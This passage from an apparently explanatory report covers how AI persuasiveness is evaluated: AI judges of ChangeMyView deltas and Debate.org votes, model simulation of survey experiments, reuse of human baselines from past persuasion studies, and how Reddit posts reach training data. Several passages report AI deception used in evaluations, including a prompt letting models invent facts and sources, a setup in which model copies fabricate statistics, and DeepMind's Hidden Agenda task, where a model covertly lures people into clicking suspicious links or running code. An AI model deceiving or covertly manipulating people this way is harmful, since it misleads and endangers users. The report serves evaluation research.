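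The wording of the task also had a large effect. All eight models gave fewer yes answers when Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from about 80% of replies to about 20%. An evaluator using Gemini to count persuaded people could therefore get a count four times as high by changing only the prompt.

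Asking which of two replies won avoids this problem, because the judge no longer has to decide how persuasive is persuasive enough. Arnaudo and colleagues did this in October 2026 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on 800 matched pairs. They compared it with several other methods:

| Method | Pairs judged correctly | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, asked directly | 56.9% | 54.2–59.9% |
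| Word count alone | 59.3% | 55.9–62.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's scores on 29 features, with learned weights | 62.6% | 59.4–66.0% |
| Tan and colleagues' features from 2016 | 63.8% | 60.4–67.0% |

The model did no better than a method that uses only the length of each reply. Their intervals overlap, so we can't conclude that the model did worse. It does seem to have done worse than Tan's features, since those two intervals don't quite overlap. All the methods judged the same pairs, so we could compare any two more precisely by taking only the pairs on which they disagree and counting how often each was right.

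The 29 features help explain GPT-5.4 mini's errors. They include concrete illustrations and structured rebuttals, and come from a language model's descriptions of how replies differ. GPT-5.4 mini scored every reply on each feature, and a statistical model fitted to other pairs determined each feature's weight. This method did nearly six points better than asking GPT-5.4 mini directly. GPT-5.4 mini apparently detects many of the relevant features of a reply but misjudges how much they matter to posters.

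Chen and colleagues found that the models preferred replies that stayed close to what the poster had already said, whereas posters tend to reward replies that bring in new vocabulary. The models also gave too little weight to emotion. Replies that relied only on emotional appeals succeeded 42% of the time with posters and 24% with the models, although there were only about 60 such replies.

Freeborn and colleagues gave the AI a harder task. They cut each discussion off at a random point and asked Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, how likely the poster was to give a delta by the end. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a delta, 0 for none), so lower is better. The larger version of Llama scored 0.312, or 0.238 after the researchers used a little data to rescale its forecasts. But the reported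 figures imply that always forecasting the overall share of deltas, without reading the discussions, would have scored about 0.231, slightly better than the rescaled forecasts.

### Votes on Debate.org

On Debate.org, which has since closed, two users argued for and against a claim over several rounds and other users voted on the result. In 2018, Esin Durmus and Claire Cardie introduced a corpus of 78,376 of these debates, with 45,348 users and 195,724 votes. Voters answered "Pro", "Con" or "Tie" when asked which side they agreed with before the debate, which side they agreed with afterwards, and who had made the more convincing arguments. User profiles can include age, gender, income, education, party and religion, along with positions on 48 "big issues" such as abortion and the death penalty, but most of the demographic information is missing.

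Votes have some advantages over deltas. Several people judge the same debate, and voters who weren't persuaded say so, while a silent poster on ChangeMyView may never have read the reply. However, voters seem to have reported both their earlier and later views when they voted, so they may have misremembered the earlier ones. They also chose which debates to vote on, and some may have voted for a friend or for the side they already supported.

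In 2024, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues turned the corpus into three tests for AI models in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* They selected 833 political debates with at least three votes and wrote a clear proposition for each, because titles such as "A Debate On The Electoral College" don't show what "Pro" means. They also left out debates in which one side wrote over 25% more than the other, which limits how much a judge can gain by favouring the longer side. For the two tests about individual voters, they used debates on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, and paid crowdworkers to answer the same questions as the models.

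| Task | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Say which side most voters found more convincing | 60.5% | 60.7% (individual voters) |
| Guess a voter's view before the debate from their traits | 42.8% | 39.3% (crowdworkers) |
| Guess the voter's view afterwards from their traits and the debate | 44.4% | 39.9% (crowdworkers) |

In these now dated results, the other models in the study did much worse at picking the more convincing side. GPT-3.5 scored 42.7%. Llama 2 scored 24.9%, which is below the 33.3% expected from random guessing among three possible answers.

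Rescala and colleagues concluded that the models performed on par with humans, but the human baseline was low. Individual voters agreed with the majority only 61% of the time, and even that figure may be too high. The paper describes the calculation in two ways, and under one of them a person's own vote may count towards the majority they're compared with. If so, when three voters split two to one, two of them automatically agree with the majority.

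The test of views after the debate is also a poor measure of persuasion. If most voters kept their original view, a judge could score well by guessing that view and ignoring the debate. GPT-4 read the debates, but it was only 1.6 points more accurate about voters' views afterwards than about their views beforehand, a difference well within the margin of error. A better test would give the judge each voter's original view, have it predict whether the debate changed that view, and include a separate score for voters who changed sides.

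Individual voters' views were more predictable than these low scores suggest. A conventional statistical model trained on voters' traits and positions predicted their pre-debate views with 55% or 58% accuracy (the paper gives both figures). The profiles therefore contained information that neither GPT-4 nor the crowdworkers used well.

### Results of past experiments

An experiment gives a better answer key because it measures the average effect of a message on many people. To predict that effect, researchers can have a model simulate the participants. They describe an imaginary person to the model, show it the message, and ask how that person would answer the survey question. They repeat this for many imaginary people, with and without the message, and subtract the average without the message from the average with it. If simulated support for a shoes-off rule averages 62 without the message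 and 54 with it, the predicted effect is −8 points.

In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions with the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, covering 476 effects and 105,165 participants. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. If both follow bell curves, that correlation means picking the larger of two effects about 82% of the time, far above the 57% that GPT-5.4 mini achieved on deltas.

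GPT-4's training data might have covered some of these experiments. The researchers therefore looked separately at studies that were still unpublished when that data ended, and found a correlation of 0.90. The model can't have memorized those results. Its training data may still have covered similar experiments, but using past results to predict new ones is a legitimate way to forecast.

The version published in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations remained high for the unpublished studies, and openly downloadable models also did well. But GPT-4 consistently predicted effects that were too large, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Correlation doesn't reveal this error.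 If three messages move people by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is still 1.

The correlation of 0.85 also comes from comparing effects across very different experiments. Some treatments are obviously stronger than others, and telling those apart is easier than ranking ten messages written for the same purpose. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once. Predicting their results is closer to choosing among drafts of a persuasive message. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

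Other researchers have had similar results, with some important exceptions:

- **One large experiment:** Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked for forecasts of a study on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.
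- **Real behaviour:** Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reached 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics research. Predictions were less reliable for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because the experiments are well known, models may have read about many of them.
- **Effects that depend on circumstances:** *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 by Cui and colleagues. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

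The weakness on interactions matters for persuasion because an argument that works on one person may fail on another. A judge that can predict only which message works best on average would be of little use for tailoring messages to individuals.

Training a model on past experiments improves its predictions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) used data from 210 experiments. Predictions improved by 71% when the model had trained on other parts of the same study, but by only 26% or 36%, depending on the version of the paper, when the study was entirely new. To test how a model handles unfamiliar topics, evaluators should therefore keep whole studies out of its training data, not just some of the messages.

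Researchers still disagree about "what exactly is being predicted", according to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents in Social Science Research* (2025). Bickley warns that a good forecast may reflect sophisticated pattern-matching rather than an understanding of why people respond as they do. This distinction matters less for safety than for science, because a propagandist only needs to know which message will work.

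Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such content might still rank existing posts by how much harm they would do, so its ability to judge could be dangerous even if it can't write anything persuasive.

### Why scores on deltas are so low

AI judges may be bad at predicting which replies received deltas because deltas are a poor record of which reply was more persuasive, because the judges are bad at assessing persuasiveness, or for both reasons.

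Part of the problem is surely that a delta records one person's reaction. Suppose reply A moves readers 2 points further than reply B on average, but individual reactions to each vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. If we pick one reader for each reply, A's reader will move further about 54% of the time. A judge that always picked the reply that is better on average would therefore score about 54% on pairs like this. With 1,000 readers for each reply, the better reply would have the larger average effect more than 99% of the time. This may be why GPT-4 could predict experiments well while newer models have trouble predicting deltas.

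Posters also may not have read the losing reply. If a share u of the outcomes had nothing to do with what the replies said, even a perfect judge would average

1 − u/2

because it could only guess in those pairs. For noise alone to explain GPT-5.4 mini's 56.9%, u would have to be about 86%. But Tan's features, which use only the text, scored 63.8% on the same pairs, so u can't be much above 72%. Deltas may well be very noisy, but GPT-5.4 mini also missed information that was in the text. Some of that information may concern length or style rather than good arguments, but the task was to predict the delta, and length and style help with that.

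In Chen and colleagues' ChangeMyView study, kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55, higher than any model's agreement with the deltas. The models may agree because they share a mistaken idea of what persuades people, but they would also agree if they had all identified the better replies and the deltas were mostly noise.

Moore and colleagues' experiment, which didn't use deltas, gives stronger evidence that AI judges are weak. Participants reported their belief on a 0–100 scale after every message from the AI. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest changed a lot early on and then partly reverted. Language models playing the participants scored about 64 out of 100 for how human their responses seemed, compared with 80 for real people. A simulator that explicitly tracked related beliefs scored 81. However, another language model assigned these scores, so they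 rely on an AI judge too. The choice of simulator also changed which AI persuaders ranked highest, which is a problem for replacing human participants with an AI judge.

The simplest way to tell the two explanations apart is to give people the same task. Chen and colleagues compared the models with the deltas, but not with other people reading the same replies. If careful readers who don't know the outcome also pick the winner 57% of the time, the problem is probably the deltas, or at least a lack of information in the text. If readers get 75% right, the models are poor judges. It would help to have several people read each pair, because a group's combined answer is usually more accurate than one person's.

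Evaluators could also test the same judge on cleaner pairs. They could require that the poster answered the losing reply, that both replies arrived early and were of similar length, and that the poster's explanation described a substantial change of mind. If 60% of the original outcomes had nothing to do with the text, and the judge was right about 67% of the others, it would score 57% overall. If only 20% of the outcomes in the cleaner pairs had nothing to do with the text, its score would rise to about 64%. A judge that scored 57% on the original pairs because it was weak would score about the same on the cleaner ones. Evaluators would need roughly 800 pairs of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a difference this large.

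The most direct approach is to show the archived replies to new participants who share the poster's view and measure how much their attitudes change. If an AI judge predicted those changes well but predicted the deltas poorly, the problem would be with the deltas. This would be expensive, because reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two replies would take about 900 readers for each reply if individual reactions varied as much as in the earlier example. As with human ratings, checking only a sample of replies would cost less.

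## Reusing messages and questions from past persuasion experiments

Evaluators who want to measure attitude change need new participants, but they can reuse most other parts of past experiments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of AI persuasion generally measure people's stated agreement with a claim before and after they read an AI's text or talk to it. Because this design is so common, evaluators can often use parts of one study in another.

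### What an evaluator can carry over

Suppose a past experiment tested a human-written message against the rule that guests should take off their shoes. An evaluator with a new AI model could reuse any of these parts:

| Part | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Issue statement | "Guests should take off their shoes" | Opinion has moved since the first experiment |
| Attitude scale | 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree) | People who already agree have little room to move |
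| Human message | 200 words against the rule | The writer earned little and made little effort |
| Control text | 200 words on an unrelated subject | It doesn't reveal what the researchers hope to find, but the message does |
| Whole procedure | Recruitment, questions, texts and payment | New participants differ from the old ones |

The evaluator could also leave out the human message and compare the AI's effect with the human message's published effect, say 9 points. This adds no expense, but it is the riskiest kind of reuse because the published effect was measured on different people years ago.

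### Anthropic's claims and arguments

At least five later studies have reused data from *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm views, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. They wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each topic, 56 in total. One claim was that emotional AI companions should be regulated.

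Three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words for every claim, knowing that the most persuasive author would earn a bonus. Five Claude models argued for the same claims under four prompts, one of which allowed them to invent facts and sources. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. Each argument's score was the average change in support among its three readers.

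The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, was not statistically significant. Newer models scored higher than older ones of the same class. All these models are now long out of date. The scores also understate how persuasive the models could be even then, because Anthropic averaged the scores across the four prompts, while someone trying to persuade people would pick the best one. The prompt that let models make things up worked best overall.

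Three readers are too few to score a single argument reliably. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of three has a standard error of 1 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.58 points, which is large when most readers moved by one point or not at all. The overall human average is much more reliable because it should be based on 56 × 3 × 3 = 504 ratings.

As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and the participants' ratings barely changed. This suggests that they weren't answering at random or agreeing with whatever they had just read. But people are certain about the freezing point of water and may answer questions about AI companions much less consistently. Someone who answers 4 might answer 5 a few minutes later just from having thought about the question. To measure such changes, a control group would have to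 answer the same question twice and read something irrelevant in between.

This weakness matters less for the comparison between AI and human arguments. If support would have risen by 0.2 points anyway, both scores are 0.2 points too high and the difference between them is still correct. But the errors cancel only if similar people read both kinds of argument. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that the readers of human arguments were much more likely to be repeat participants. It also notes that Anthropic compared averages across all claims instead of comparing arguments for the same claim.

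### How later researchers reused the data

Every argument in Anthropic's data supports its claim, which is a problem for researchers who need arguments on both sides. The supporting and opposing claims on a topic also aren't always exact opposites. For example, one claim says society should restrict anti-ageing therapies for ethical reasons, and another says they should be available even if they are expensive. Someone who opposes restrictions but objects to the price could reject both.

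Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, ran into this problem when they adapted the claims into 29 debate topics. They wanted a human-written text for and against each topic, so they kept Anthropic's arguments and paid people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to write the missing texts. They asked the new writers only to argue for a side, whereas Anthropic's writers had been competing for a bonus. They acknowledge that the two sets of texts may therefore not be equally persuasive.

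Each of the 33 participants read one text by a human and one by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had four debates with the model. In the most elaborate kind of debate, one copy of the model suggested how to appeal to the participant, a second made up suitable statistics, and a third wrote the reply.

| | Average shift on the 1–7 scale | Share who moved the intended way |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.83 | 32% |
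| AI text | 0.72 | 46% |
| Debate with three copies of the model | 1.15 | 51% |

The margin of error for each average is about 0.45 points, so the study can't show which was best. The human texts scored higher than the AI texts on one measure and lower on the other, partly because two readers of human texts moved by five points each, which added about 2 × 5 ÷ 33 = 0.3 points to the human average.

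*ToMAP* (2025), a study that trains AI models to persuade, uses Anthropic's claims as test topics. Its scoring requires two contradictory statements for each topic, so the researchers had GPT-4o write them. This is sensible, but the ratings Anthropic collected for the original claims don't apply to the rewritten ones.

*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) uses all 56 claims to test whether AI agents, rather than people, can be persuaded to change their opinions. To study whether persuasion then affects how agents do other work, the researchers picked five claims that Anthropic's human readers had given extreme final ratings, which they took as a sign of strong persuasion. But a high final rating may only mean that readers agreed from the start, so the change in rating would have been a better measure.

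Other researchers check AI judges against the ratings. *Persuasion Index* counts a reader as persuaded if their rating rose by more than 1 point, which means at least 2 because readers chose whole numbers. Anyone who started at 6 or 7 could therefore never count as persuaded. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) had a model predict the final rating from the claim, the argument and the first rating. A model that repeated the first rating would usually be right or one point off.

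The latter study divides 3,939 samples into 70% for training and 15% each for development and testing. But Anthropic's design had three people read each argument, so the samples should contain only about 1,300 different arguments. If the researchers divided the samples at random, about 91% of the test samples would share an argument with the training set (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). Anyone reusing the data should keep all three readers of an argument in the same split, and preferably all the arguments for a claim.

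### Donation dialogues and whole procedures

Some experiments record what people do with their money. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired up online workers and randomly chose one of each pair to be the persuader. The persuader was asked to persuade the other person to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. They talked for at least ten turns, and then each privately entered a donation. This produced 1,017 dialogues between people.

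Of the people whom someone had tried to persuade, 54% donated, compared with 42% of the persuaders. Because roles were assigned at random, the 12-point gap is a fair estimate of the difference between hearing the appeal and making it. We can't tell how many people would have donated without a conversation, because the study had no such group. Making an appeal for ten turns may also persuade the person who makes it, so the effect of hearing the appeal could well be larger when compared with no conversation.

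*Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020) describes an early donation chatbot trained on these dialogues. The chatbot classified what the user had said, chose its next move by preset rules and turned that move into a sentence. Current models can hold such a conversation without this training, so the dialogues are now more useful as a human baseline and as a procedure to copy. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a donation experiment for the same charity and included the missing control group, 341 people who had a non-political conversation. This let them report how much the AI added to donations instead of just how much people gave.

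Google DeepMind built a set of persuasion tasks for its dangerous-capability evaluations in 2024 and has run them on several models. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on one of its openly downloadable models, gives results for four of the tasks but doesn't name the earlier experiments behind them. One task, Money Talks, closely resembles *Persuasion for Good*. Participants learn that they will receive a £20 bonus, and the model tries to talk them into giving some of it to charity. Google also asked people who hadn't talked to a chatbot how much they would like to give. The average amounts for this group and for participants who talked to each of four models all fell between £2.61 and £4.10, with no significant differences. Without that baseline, it would have looked as if the chatbots had talked people into giving several pounds each.

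In another task, Web of Lies, the persuader argues for either the right or the wrong answer to a factual question, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. Human persuaders shifted beliefs towards wrong answers by 23% on average, while Gemma 2 had almost no effect. But the human average has a margin of error of 14 points, so a model that shifted beliefs by only 15% would have been hard to tell apart from people. This makes the baseline too imprecise to show when a model is as persuasive as people.

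The other two tasks have no human baseline. In Charm Offensive, participants chat with the model as if with an old friend and then say whether they felt a connection. In Hidden Agenda, the model poses as a study aid while trying to get people to click a suspicious link, find an email address or run unknown code. About a third of Gemma 2's participants clicked the link. Google thinks many people complied because they trusted a study on Prolific, which would make the figure a poor guide to how often the trick would work elsewhere.

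### The effect estimate

The main result of an experiment on attitude change is the effect estimate:

effect = mean change in the treated group − mean change in the control group

The treated group reads the message. If a news story breaks during the experiment, it should affect both groups about equally, so its influence cancels out.

When researchers randomly assign people to large groups, the groups start with about the same average opinion. The difference between the groups' final answers estimates the same effect without anyone having to answer twice. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) used this method in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* with six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote new articles on the same topics. The researchers then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the main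 point of each original article.

| | Share who agreed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% | |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
| GPT-3 article | 43.5% | 19.1 points |

The control group needed no extra people because each participant read articles on two topics and gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything about them.

GPT-3 did slightly worse than the propagandists, partly because two of its 18 articles failed to make the intended point. Without those two, agreement rose to 45.6% and the gap was no longer significant. When the researchers gave GPT-3 better-written prompts and counted only the best of its three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. But they used the same participants' answers to pick the best articles, so some of that gain is luck.

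These effects are very large for a single article, probably because few Americans had an opinion on the claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall with Mexico. People are harder to persuade on familiar policies. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on issues including a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban, and found effects of about 2 to 4 points on a 0–100 scale.

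If a new model moved people by 10 points on gun control, the effect would look weak compared with the propaganda result but very strong compared with the policy one. The two studies also use different units, since one counts people who agree and the other averages their scores. In their meta-analysis, Hölbling and colleagues dealt with different units by dividing effects by the standard deviation of people's answers. This puts the results on one scale but doesn't adjust for an obscure claim being easier to argue for than a gun ban.

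### Why an old human effect can mislead

Even when the statement, scale and message stay the same, an old effect may no longer apply. Suppose an experiment in 2018 tested a human message against the shoes-off rule. By 2026, the rule has become much less popular. An evaluator now tests an AI message and, to be safe, also reruns the human one. These are invented averages for agreement with the rule:

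| | Before | After | Change | Effect against the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 control | 70 | 69 | −1 | |
| 2018 human message | 70 | 60 | −10 | 9 points |
| 2026 control | 40 | 39 | −1 | |
| 2026 AI message | 40 | 33 | −7 | 6 points |
| 2026 human message | 40 | 35 | −5 | 4 points |

The AI message is more persuasive than the human message with today's participants, but an evaluator who skipped the rerun would compare the AI's 6 points with the published 9 and conclude the opposite. The human message has lost more than half its effect because many of the people it could have persuaded have already changed their minds. Comparing final averages would be even more misleading. The AI group ended at 33 and the old human group at 60, but that 27-point difference mostly reflects eight years of changing opinion.

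Differences between samples can be just as misleading. Suppose a message moves renters by 12 points and homeowners by 2. In a sample with equal numbers of each, its average effect is 7 points. In a sample with 20% renters, it is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 points.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) planned to show some participants a campaign ad against raising the US minimum wage, but a technical fault left the screen blank. They instead used a result from the 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, in which a similar ad had increased opposition by 9.7 percentage points. Both studies had recruited people on Prolific, and the two samples differed only slightly on ten measured traits. Yet when the researchers gave more weight to the earlier participants who resembled the new ones, the ad's estimated effect fell to 5.9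 points. The AI models averaged 13.6 points, so the adjustment increased their lead over the ad from 3.9 points to 7.7.

This kind of weighting is much better than using the published figure as it stands, but it can correct only for traits that both studies measured. If nobody had asked whether participants rented or owned their homes, weighting couldn't have corrected the shoe example.

Published effects can also be too high because evaluators tend to pick messages that did well. If ten messages each have a true effect of 5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 2, the highest estimate will average about 5 + 1.54 × 2 = 8.1 points. An AI message with a true effect of 7 would then seem weaker than a human message with a true effect of 5.

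Researchers who compare texts from different periods have a related problem, because the topics may change as well as the writer. *Generative propaganda* compares articles from a state-backed website before and after it adopted AI tools. The site's topics had also changed, so the researchers used only articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Ceilings and guesses about the aim

People who already agree with a message can't move much further towards it. If everyone starts at 95 out of 100, a message that would otherwise move them by 6 points and one that would otherwise move them by 12 can both move them by only 5. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low and 3.7 points among those whose initial agreement was fairly high. They think this may partly be because people who already agreed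 had less room to move up the scale.

Bai and colleagues excluded people who scored above 95 before assigning anyone to a message. Among the rest, the AI messages worked slightly better on people who were already more supportive, so room to move toward the message's position isn't all that matters. Chen and colleagues (2026) gave everyone room to move in their second experiment by having chatbots argue against each participant's existing view. But the human ads in their earlier research argued for the same side to everybody, so an evaluator can't fairly compare those ads with chatbots that addressed only opponents.

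Participants who rate a claim, read an argument for it and then see the claim again can also easily guess what the researchers want. Anthropic warns that some people may have reported a bigger change than they felt, which would make effects look larger, while others may have stayed close to their first answer, which would make effects look smaller. A control text can't completely remove either tendency. For example, one of Bai and colleagues' control texts was about the history of skiing, which gives readers no hint that they should become more supportive of a smoking ban.

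Some evidence suggests that participants guessing a study's purpose isn't a major problem. Bai and colleagues cite research suggesting that it usually has little influence on online survey experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues still detected a small effect of their AI conversations five to ten months later, when people had little reason to please the researchers. Evaluators can reduce the risk by asking for an opinion only once, as Goldstein and colleagues did, but they then need more participants for the same precision.

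### Short texts and cheap writing

Most reusable human messages are short texts, but people often use AI in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the same models in both formats. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6. A chatbot could therefore beat a human message from a past experiment by about 3 points even if the AI's arguments were no better.

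The gap isn't always this large. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) compared a chatbot, a single AI message, patient material written by experts and no message. The chatbot increased people's intention to take a stool test by 0.64 standard deviations, the single AI message by 0.60 and the expert material by 0.35. Neither AI format increased people's intention to have a colonoscopy significantly more than the expert material did, so an evaluator who had reused only one of the two questions would have missed this difference.

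Comparing a chatbot with a leaflet is fair when a health service is deciding whether to replace its leaflets with a chatbot. But an evaluator who wants to know whether AI argues better than people should compare AI and human arguments in the same format.

Low pay for human writers is harder to correct after the fact. Bai and colleagues promised $100 to the most persuasive of 50 human writers on the smoking ban, an average bonus of $2 each. When Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with human persuaders, coached elite debaters were about twice as persuasive as ordinary online workers. Reusing a public set of amateur arguments means comparing every new model with the same modest effort, so a growing AI lead over those arguments doesn't show that the AI has overtaken skilled people.

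Evaluators can instead use messages written by professionals. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on political topics. GPT-4o was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall. This was a harder test than Anthropic's, although GPT-4o is now an old model.

### Rerunning the human message

The best way to control for changes in opinion and differences between samples is to test the old human message again alongside the new AI one. Evaluators recruit one group of people, randomly assign each person to one of the two messages, and ask everyone the same questions at the same time. This doesn't correct for an old message that is short or was written with little effort.

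In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues compared a chatbot with a three-minute video about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. They chose the video, in which a teacher describes excellent students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status, because it had been very persuasive in earlier research. On a five-point scale, the video moved people by 0.349 points and the chatbot by 0.363, and their effects were still about equal after five weeks. The researchers measured the video's effect again, so it didn't matter for the comparison whether luck had inflated the original result.

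They then tested shorter campaign ads on three issues, and the chatbot still wasn't more persuasive. In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, newer models increased support for the same college policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short human video shown in the same experiment. This comparison is much firmer evidence than their minimum-wage one, which relied on the borrowed effect.

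The main cost is participants. In Bai and colleagues' smoking experiment, about 300 people read each kind of message. The AI messages did 0.26 points better than the human ones, with a margin of error of 1.86 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point, the experiment would have needed about 2,100 readers for each kind. Paying 4,200 people £12 an hour for a ten-minute survey would cost £8,400 before fees. Asking a language model to predict the effect on people would be far cheaper, but its prediction could be wrong by more than the difference the evaluator wants to measure.

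A control group of the same size would add another £4,200. Evaluators who want to know only which message is better can do without one, because the control group's change cancels out:

(AI − control) − (human − control) = AI − human

If an evaluator only wants to know whether an AI message is more persuasive than a human message from a past experiment, rerunning the human message takes two new groups of participants, one for each message. Reusing the effect measured in the past experiment also takes two, one for the AI message and one for the control. Reusing the effect is less precise, because the comparison combines the sampling error of four groups instead of two. If all the groups are the same size, its margin of error is about 40% larger. However, without a control group, evaluators can't tell whether either message changed anyone's mind, and safety tests usually need to know that too.

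Evaluators who test several AI models at the same time can compare them all with one human group. With four models, a human group and a control group, only a sixth of the participants read the human message. But if evaluators reuse that group's result for next year's models, they are again relying on an old measurement. They could rerun the human message with a smaller group each year to check whether its effect has changed, and pay for a full-sized group if it has. If the message contains false claims, as the propaganda did, they would also have to tell each new group afterwards that what they read may have been untrue.

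## How forum posts reach training data and what that can distort

A model's training data may already include the forum discussions or old experiments used to test it. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further on smaller collections, such as pairs of better and worse answers. Either stage can include ChangeMyView discussions.

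### From the forum into the training data

Public archives of Reddit are the best-documented route into training data. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open collection of training text that includes about 378 million Reddit posts and comments from the Pushshift archive. These date from December 2005 to March 2023, a period that covers every discussion in Tan's corpus. *Paloma* (2023), a test of how well models predict different kinds of text, ranks ChangeMyView twelfth by number of posts among the forums in the same Reddit data. ChangeMyView may rank this high partly because Soldaini and colleagues dropped posts shorter than 400 characters and comments shorter than 500, and ChangeMyView's rules require posts of at least 500 characters.

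To decide how to store discussions, Soldaini and colleagues also trained small models on three versions of the Reddit data: every post and comment as a separate document, comments joined into dialogues, and whole discussions. They used separate documents because that version gave the best results. A model trained on Dolma may therefore have processed the shoe post, a reply to it and the poster's delta as three documents, with nothing to show that they belong together. This probably hides, in most cases, whether a reply changed the poster's mind. Some outcomes could still be clear from the delta comment alone, because posters who award a delta have to explain what changed their mind and may repeat the winning argument.

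Other developers may keep discussions together. Source Cooperative hosts a Reddit archive that runs from June 2005 to December 2025, so a test that uses posts from 2024 or 2025 may still include text that a new model was trained on.

A web crawl, which downloads pages automatically, can also capture a whole discussion, with the poster's delta directly below the reply that earned it. About 80% of the text in Dolma comes from one such crawl, Common Crawl, but it is unclear how much of ChangeMyView that includes. A mention of Reddit in a model's documentation doesn't always mean that the model was trained on Reddit posts. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, according to EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*.

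Research copies are smaller, but they can contain the answer key for a test of AI judges. Each record in one *Webis-CMV-20* (2020) file contains a post, a reply with a delta and a reply without one. The file is compressed, so a crawler looking for web pages would probably skip it, but a developer could add it to training data on purpose.

Some copies of forum posts exist specifically for training. Stanford's Human Preferences dataset contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments, 41,646 of them from ChangeMyView. It is meant for training reward models, which score a language model's answers during later training. In each pair, the preferred comment got more votes despite being posted later. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) lists 93,301 pairs from this dataset among its training data. If ChangeMyView's share was the same as in the full dataset, about 10,000 of them came from the forum. Votes reflect what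 the forum's readers liked rather than what changed the poster's mind, so these pairs reveal which comments earned deltas only to the extent that votes and deltas agree.

Reddit text can also enter training data in rewritten form. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model with openly documented training data, describes a set of artificial questions and answers named "Reddit To Flashcards" that makes up 5.9% of the text used in midtraining, a stage after pretraining. It is unclear whether any of it came from ChangeMyView. A search for exact copies is less likely to find a rewritten discussion, even though the arguments may still be there.

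Forum posts can also reach training data through academic papers, some of which quote forum replies and identify the winner. Dolma includes nearly 39 million papers. *Olmo 3* describes a collection of 238 million PDF documents, mainly from academic sites and dating up to December 2024, of which 108 million remained after filtering. Papers can contain only a tiny part of the forum, but a model trained on one may be given the two replies, the outcome and a description of the test on the same page.

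Finally, AI companies can pay for access. Fortune (2024) reported that a deal with Reddit allows OpenAI to train its models on Reddit content, and Google reportedly pays $60 million a year for a similar arrangement, according to TechCrunch. OpenAI, which built the best-known ChangeMyView test, therefore has permission to train on the same forum. OpenAI said the test was unrelated to the deal, but that statement is about where the test posts came from, and the models could still have been trained on those posts already.

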